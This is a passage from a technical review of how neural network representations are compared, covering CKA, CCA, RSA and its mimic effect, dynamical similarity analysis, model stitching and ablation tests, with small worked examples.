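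Training changes a network greatly, so trained and untrained networks are easy to tell apart. Comparing the scores with the models' behaviour is more informative. Bo and colleagues trained a linear readout on each model's activations and checked whether pairs of models made similar predictions and mistakes. Linear CKA and Procrustes matched these similarities in behaviour best. Their emphasis on large components can therefore be useful in ordinary trained networks, even though it misleads in some constructed cases.

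*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) similarly found that scores that preserve geometry distinguish model families well, while CCA-based scores do so only weakly.

The result does not hold for every kind of network. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) compared recurrent networks with full, partial or no pretraining. CKA and Procrustes did not separate these groups correctly, but dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity changes over time, did. Its distance from the fully pretrained group was 0.34 for networks with partial pretraining and 0.60 for those with none.

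### Checks to run before reporting a score

**Using enough inputs and a debiased estimator can help avoid misleadingly high CKA scores.** If ordinary CKA is high and debiased CKA is near zero, the similarity probably comes from having too few inputs. Repeating the calculation on random subsets shows whether the score has settled. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable with 10,000 images. A nonlinear version that emphasises close neighbours still varied slightly more with 30,000.

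Shuffling the inputs shows how much similarity arises by chance, but not how much comes from training. Two untrained networks can have similar representations because both preserve similarities between the input images. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, although their filters looked very different. Claims about learning therefore require a baseline score from untrained networks of the same architecture.

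**Removing the largest components and the most distant inputs tests whether they dominate the score.** In the example with four pictures, the two systems that share only the brightness unit have a CKA score of 0.99. Removing the largest component from each lowers the score to 0. This check does not depend on the axes. Leaving out the inputs with the longest centred activation vectors tests for outliers in the same way. The number to remove is arbitrary, so it is best to report results for several cut-offs.

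**Use scores with different invariances.** The pattern of agreement between them can suggest an explanation, which the other checks can then test:

| Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| CKA high, CCA low | The networks share their large components but not their small ones |
| CKA low, CCA high | The same information appears at different scales, or a few distant inputs dominate CKA |
| Procrustes high, soft matching of units low | The geometry is similar, but individual units differ |
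| Nearest neighbours similar, debiased CKA low | The networks agree on close inputs but not on larger distances |

CCA is informative here only with many more inputs than units.

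## When similar geometry does not mean similar computation

A similarity score can pass all these checks and still lead to a wrong conclusion about what two networks do. Networks with similar geometry don't always compute their answers in the same way, though researchers often infer that they do. Networks can also have the same input-output function but different geometry, so researchers can be wrong when they infer from a low score that two networks do different things.

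A small linear network shows both failures. Suppose each of the four pictures from the earlier example has a brightness b and a kind k, both either 1 or −1. Three networks respond to them as follows:

| Network | Hidden units | Readout weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | k and 0 | 1 and 0 | k |
| B | k and 10b | 1 and 0 | k |
| C | k and 10b | 0 and 0.1 | b |

Networks A and B compute the same function, but their linear CKA is only 0.01 because brightness has a hundred times the variance of object kind in network B. Networks B and C have identical hidden layers, so no similarity score computed on those layers can distinguish them, even though one network outputs the object's kind and the other its brightness.

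### Different features can produce the same distances

Two hidden layers can also have similar geometry even when they respond to different properties of the inputs. Suppose one layer responds only to the shape of objects and another only to how shiny they are. If objects with similar shapes are also similarly shiny, the two tables of distances match and RSA gives a high score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2022).

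Their simplest demonstration uses inputs with two coordinates. In the first system, the similarity of two inputs depends on the distance between them. In the second, it depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Each test set has one group of living things and one group of objects:

| Test set | Group centres | Distance between centres | Angle between centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and bicycles | (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 76° |
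| Dogs and aeroplanes | (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 0° |

Both systems separate birds from bicycles, and their similarity tables for those inputs are highly correlated. Only the first system separates dogs from aeroplanes, so the correlation is low for those inputs. The correlation between the same two systems therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

Dujmović and colleagues then trained one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and others on copies in which a single coloured pixel marked the category. The others learned to rely on the pixel, classifying marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at about chance.

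On marked images, the RSA score depended on the position of the pixel. In one version, categories that were far apart in the ordinary network also had pixels that were far apart, and the score between the pixel network and the ordinary network was about as high as between two ordinary networks. With other pixel positions, the score was much lower. On unmarked images, it was low for every version.

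Moving the pixels lowered the score, which should not have happened if the networks had similar hidden layers and differed only in the classifier on top.

Dujmović and colleagues also found this effect when comparing networks with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. A network that relied on small white patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on natural images did, provided the positions of the patches followed the distances in the recordings.

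In these experiments, the researchers arranged the pixels or patches to fit a known table of distances, which would rarely happen by accident. Their last experiment avoids this objection because they placed the pixels according to the category tree alone, with animate categories near each other and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting networks matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained network did, while random placement gave a significantly lower score.

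Any feature that varies with the category tree could therefore produce a high score, and colour and texture probably vary this way in natural images. Dujmović and colleagues call the resulting error probable but acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether such features explain any published result.

Dujmović and colleagues argue against defining a representation as a set of relations between inputs, because those relations change with the choice of stimuli. A defender of RSA could use this definition to claim that two systems with the same relations represent the world in the same way, but it discards information many researchers want, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by their shine.

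### Information that a network does not use

A hidden layer can contain information that the rest of the network ignores, such as the value of the brightness unit in network B. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, tested whether similarity scores distinguish information the network uses from information it ignores. They disabled groups of units and measured how this changed both the network's own performance and what a linear decoder could read from the layer.

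Every score tested was more sensitive to changes in decodable information than to changes in performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than versions of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for changes in performance.

We should expect this from the formulas, because they use only the activations, and the activations don't determine which directions the next layer's weights use. Removing the brightness unit from network B raises its CKA with network A from 0.01 to 1 without changing any of B's outputs.

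### The same path with different dynamics

A recurrent network's dynamics are the rule that computes each state from the previous state and the current input. For example, a network with one unit might keep its whole state at each step and add the input, so xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ. Another one-unit network might keep only half its state and add the input, so xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ.

| | Full memory | Leaky memory |
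|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| States | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Remainder of a disturbance of 1 after three steps | 1 | 0.125 |
| Variance after three steps with noise of variance 1 | 3 | 1.31 |

The two paths are identical, so no measure of their length, bending or similarity can distinguish the memories. The difference appears only when something pushes the state off the path.

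Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), introduced by Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, compares the rules instead of the paths. It has four steps:

1. Combine each state with several earlier states into one long vector. With enough such coordinates, a linear rule can often approximate nonlinear dynamics.
2. Whiten these vectors and keep the largest components.
3. Fit a matrix that predicts each vector from the one before it.
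4. Compare the matrices of the two systems after the best rotation.

If the two matrices are A and B, the distance is

d(A, B) = min over rotations C of ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖.

C appears twice because a change of basis affects the state both before and after the step. Because of the whitening, DSA is also invariant under invertible linear maps of the states, as long as the map does not change which components the method keeps. The same condition applies to SVCCA.

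Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 recurrent networks trained to remember the last pulse, 1 or −1, on each of three channels. Earlier work had found that such networks share dynamics with eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered pulses. Procrustes distances grouped the networks by architecture, but DSA distances were close to zero for all pairs, and a classifier using them could barely identify the architecture.

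A second test did the reverse, comparing three types of network that accumulated evidence with different dynamics, one of them leaky. The researchers adjusted the inputs so that the average paths looked the same. A classifier using DSA distances identified the network type almost perfectly, while Procrustes distances between the average paths did not separate the types.

That comparison favours DSA because it used the individual noisy runs, while Procrustes used only their averages. Geometry can contain the missing information if we include the noise. In the example above, the variance after three steps is 3 for the full memory and 1.31 for the leaky one. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* does this by comparing the fluctuations around the average path as well as the path itself.

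Ostrow and colleagues also applied DSA to trajectories across training checkpoints, using summary statistics of weights and activations from convolutional networks trained with four learning rules. A linear classifier using the DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for a linear classifier in earlier work. The same learning rule generates different paths from different starting weights.

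The original method does not separate a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) describes a version that does. In the memory example, recording the inputs is enough to separate the two, because the leaky memory's states and inputs fit xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + uₜ and no other linear rule of this form, even without noise.

### When two sets of dynamics count as the same

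DSA is designed to detect conjugacy, where a reversible relabelling of states turns one system's dynamics into the other's. If f and g are the two systems' update rules and h is the relabelling, then h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, so taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step.

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) shows that DSA can report a difference between equivalent systems and can also miss a difference between systems that are not equivalent. As an example of the first error, suppose that a state x halves at every step and that we record y = x³ instead of x. Cubing is reversible, so the two descriptions are conjugate, but y shrinks to an eighth of its value at every step. DSA fits the 1 × 1 matrices 0.5 and 0.125 and reports a distance of 0.375.

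Ostrow and colleagues suggest searching over all invertible matrices C if only conjugacy matters. This doesn't help here, because multiplying a single number by C and then by C⁻¹ leaves it unchanged.

To illustrate the opposite error, treating different systems as the same, Godara and colleagues compare two systems in which endless sequences of symbols move one place at each step. One system uses two symbols and the other uses three. A single step leaves two sequences unchanged in the first system and three in the second, so no relabelling of the sequences can turn one system into the other. But the infinite matrices that DSA approximates are equal up to a rotation, so even a perfect approximation would not separate the systems.

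Conjugacy-based similarity analysis, an alternative to DSA, starts with a set of candidate relabellings, computes the matrix each one produces, and keeps the one that best aligns the two systems. In one test, the same ten systems were described with two different sets of mathematical functions. Distances between the two descriptions should match the distances within one description. The correlation between them was 0.98 for the new method and 0.67 for DSA.

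In all these tests, however, the family contained the correct relabelling. A researcher comparing two trained networks does not know which family to search.

Conjugacy can also be too loose. Any two memories that lose a fixed fraction of their state at each step are conjugate, even if one loses 1 per cent and the other 90 per cent. A researcher who wants to know how quickly a network forgets needs a measure that distinguishes them, such as DSA, which is sensitive to the rate. Godara and colleagues accept that weaker forms of similarity than conjugacy may suit other questions, provided the claim matches the measure.

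### The same function with different geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how much the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network can vary without affecting its fit to the training data. The network computes h = W₁x and y = W₂h, so the output depends only on the product W₂W₁. The Gram matrix of the hidden layer has the entries

hᵢ · hⱼ = xᵢᵀW₁ᵀW₁xⱼ,

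which depend on W₁ alone. A change of basis A therefore puts AᵀA in the middle of this expression.

The hidden layer can also respond to parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task. Network B, for example, has a separate brightness unit that does not affect the output. A single unit can also combine brightness, b, with the answer, k. If the hidden units are k + b and b, readout weights of 1 and −1 cancel the brightness and leave k. Braun and colleagues prove a formula that covers all these possibilities. It allows almost any geometry, including a solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant.

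The geometry becomes unique if we also require the smallest weights. Suppose the network's function is the matrix M, and write it as M = USVᵀ. Here S is a diagonal matrix of positive singular values, and U and V have orthonormal columns. Among all pairs of weights with W₂W₁ = M, those with the smallest sum of squares are

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is any matrix with orthonormal columns. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, W₁ᵀW₁ = V√S RᵀR√S Vᵀ = VSVᵀ. The free choice R has disappeared, so all the smallest solutions have the same Gram matrix. They differ only by rotations, and every rotation-invariant measure gives them the same value.

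Even then, a feature's variance does not measure how well the network computes it. If the outputs are 3b and k, the singular values are 3 and 1, so brightness has three times the variance of kind in the hidden layer. The network computes both outputs exactly, but brightness contributes nine times as much to the squared size of the Gram matrix that CKA uses.

Braun and colleagues ask what could push a network towards such a solution. Noise in the inputs cannot, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data does not require it either. Noise in the weights does favour compact solutions, because the expected error grows with

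‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where the columns of X are the inputs. In network B, noise in the readout weights causes 101 times as much squared error as in network A, because it also multiplies the large brightness activations. Minimising this expression also gives a unique Gram matrix, which is the same as that of the smallest weights if the inputs are whitened.

Training with a penalty on large weights could have a similar effect, which may be one reason separately trained networks often look alike. If so, their similarity comes partly from training that favors compact solutions and partly from the function they compute.

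In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved networks randomly among solutions with the same error. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably when either network was free to vary, and stayed constant when both were restricted to one of two compact types of solution. But comparing one compact type with the other gave an imperfect score even when both networks computed the same function. Linear regression scores depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

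Nonlinear networks can also differ in hidden geometry while making the same predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden activations into a picture of two elephants. This changed the network's exact outputs but not the predicted class of any training image.

Other changes to a network preserve its outputs exactly, such as adding units with outgoing weights of zero, or duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes can greatly alter the Gram matrix. A test that only permutes or rotates existing units cannot detect whether a measure is sensitive to these changes, because they add units.

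### Nearly equal outputs do not fix the geometry

Roeder and colleagues proved that two models with identical predictions have the same final representation up to an invertible linear map, given enough varied answers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail completely if the predictions are only nearly identical.

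Two models can choose the same correct label but rank the wrong labels differently. Suppose two classifiers each have two final units and a vector for each of four labels. The first places the vectors for cat, dog, ship and truck at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The second swaps dog and ship. In both, each image's activation vector has length 1 and points in the direction of its correct label.

The dot products of these vectors determine the probabilities, as in the models that Roeder and colleagues studied. The usual measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. As the label vectors get longer, the models become more confident:

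| Length of label vectors | Probability of the correct label | KL divergence | Mean CCA correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 0.5 |

For a picture of a cat, the first model gives dog a higher probability than ship, and the second does the reverse. These differences in log-probability grow with the length of the vectors, but the probabilities that weight them shrink much faster than the differences grow. The activation vectors don't change, so the CCA correlation stays at 0.5, even though invertible linear maps don't affect this score. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean CCA correlation stayed at about 0.001.

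A similar rearrangement also appeared in trained networks. Two ResNet18 classifiers with two final units had nearly the same CIFAR-10 test loss, 1.19 and 1.18. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The mean CCA correlation was 0.55.

Nielsen and colleagues describe the networks' predictions as close, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, nearly as large as the test loss. The result therefore shows that equal performance does not guarantee similar geometry, but it is much weaker evidence about models with nearly equal outputs. The networks also had only two final units to represent ten classes, and larger representations may behave differently.

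Two models with close predictions do have similar geometry if closeness is measured with a stricter distance. For each label, Nielsen and colleagues measure how much the gap between the two models' scaled log-probabilities varies across inputs. They repeat this with inputs and labels exchanged, and the largest variation determines the distance. Unlikely labels count as much as likely ones, so the distance also captures disagreements about wrong answers.

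If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the two models' M-dimensional final representations is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity measure accounts for the invertible maps that preserve the outputs. The theorem requires that the activation vectors and the label vectors each vary in all M dimensions, and that each label's log-probability relative to a reference label varies across inputs.

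The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of units. This threshold is 0.25 for two units and 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks had a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem does not guarantee any similarity between them.

In practice, the link may be stronger than the bound guarantees. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units on an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs. Wider networks made predictions that were closer to each other under the new distance, and their final representations were more similar, even where the bound gave no guarantee.

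### Choosing stimuli that separate the explanations

The simplest response to the mimic effect is to change the inputs. If two systems match on photographs in which shape and shine go together, a researcher can test them on dull balloons and shiny dogs. Dujmović and colleagues recommend experiments that vary one feature at a time, as well as "controversial" stimuli, about which competing models make different predictions. In the later paper *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues again call for images manipulated on theoretical grounds.

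Measuring similarity on several datasets is a weaker version of the same check. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* cautions that similarity on one dataset need not carry over to others. But if shape and shine are correlated in every dataset, the scores will be misleading even though they agree.

Better stimuli can rule out a particular explanation only if the researcher has thought of it. Answer length was easy to identify as a confound for directness. Natural images contain far more features that could be confounds, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes the ones researchers haven't identified.

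### What a score implies about decoding

Another response is to interpret the scores more modestly. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) assume that the next layer or brain region can easily use whatever a linear decoder can read. They point out that shifts, rotations and uniform rescaling leave most similarity scores unchanged, and that nearly the same set of changes leaves decoding accuracy unchanged.

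A short calculation makes the link precise for two scores. Let X and Y be centred representation matrices with Gram matrices K and L, and let z be a list of random target values, one per input, that are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. If we fit a linear decoder with a very strong penalty on its weights, its predictions from X are proportional to Kz, and those from Y to Lz. The average overlap between the two sets of predictions is then

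E[(Kz) · (Lz)] = Tr(KL).

Dividing by the norms ‖K‖ and ‖L‖ gives linear CKA. Without a penalty, the decoder projects z onto the patterns that each system's units can form. If both systems have the same number of independent units, the same calculation then gives the mean squared CCA correlation.

CKA therefore measures how well two systems agree, on average over random targets, when their decoders can use only small weights. CCA measures the same agreement when the decoders have no limit on their weights. This is why CKA is only 0.01 for networks A and B, even though a decoder with no limit on its weights can read the kind of object perfectly from either network.

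When responses are noisy, the decoder must also handle the noise. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* notes that a single decoder shows one projection of the geometry, while the full table of distances captures the information available in any linear projection. The distances capture this only if the activations are first transformed so that the noise is equal in all directions.

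These results let us interpret a similarity score as a measure of available information, assuming that the relevant readout is linear. They average over random targets, most of which the network never computes, so a high average does not show that the two systems read out the same thing. Networks B and C are an example.

### Connecting one network to another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of a second through a small trainable map, usually linear. They train only the map and measure the combined network's performance. If the map can be any invertible matrix, it can undo any linear change of basis, so the best possible performance does not depend on the basis used for either layer.

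Stitching can work in one direction but not the other. A readout that needs both b and k cannot work with network A's hidden layer, which contains only k, but network A's readout can work with a hidden layer that contains both. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) links the stitching loss to how much information a given type of map can extract, and finds that stitching is often asymmetric in practice. It therefore recommends testing both directions.

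The paper also concludes that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. Two representations are functionally similar in this sense if a task solvable from one is also solvable from the other. The original networks can still have different outputs, so this conclusion is consistent with the example of networks B and C.

Successful stitching can also be misleading evidence of similar computation. Smith, Mannering and Marcu stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and even connected clustered random noise to networks trained on handwritten digits or natural images. A classifier's later layers mainly need inputs that fall into the right groups. If the noise has one cluster per class, the trainable stitching map can send each cluster to where the network represents that class.

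Successful stitching therefore shows that a representation contains enough information for the later layers to do the task after some adjustment. Success is more informative when the stitching map is more restricted, because the map can then do less of the task itself. Noise and networks with very different biases are useful controls because they show how much success to expect without shared features.

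### Changing activations and watching the output

Interventions test more directly what a network uses. Removing the brightness unit destroys network C's output but does not affect network B's. Neither similarity scores nor decoders can detect this difference, because both use only the hidden layer's activations. Hayne and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should evaluate similarity scores with ablation tests, which disable parts of a network and measure the damage.

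The invariance test also applies to interventions. Setting the first coordinate of the residual stream to zero removes a different direction after a rotation, so the effect depends on the basis. Removing a chosen unit vector d from the activation h, by replacing h with h − (d · h)d, avoids this problem. If we rotate the stream and d together, the result rotates too, and the rotated model gives the same output as the original model with d removed.

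In a ReLU layer, the units are natural parts to remove, but the effect of removing one depends on how the network distributes computation across its units. If we duplicate a unit as above, removing one copy takes away only half of the original unit's contribution. A small effect can therefore mean either that the unit is unimportant or that another unit computes the same thing. Removing correlated units together helps to tell these cases apart.

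Large interventions can also produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response to them may reveal little about its ordinary computation. One remedy is to replace an activation with its value for another real input. For example, while network B processes a picture of a dark animal, we could replace the activation of its object-kind unit with the value from a picture of a dark vehicle. The output changes from animal to vehicle, as it should if the network uses that unit to represent the kind of object. Swapping the brightness unit's activations between a dark animal and a light one does not change the output.
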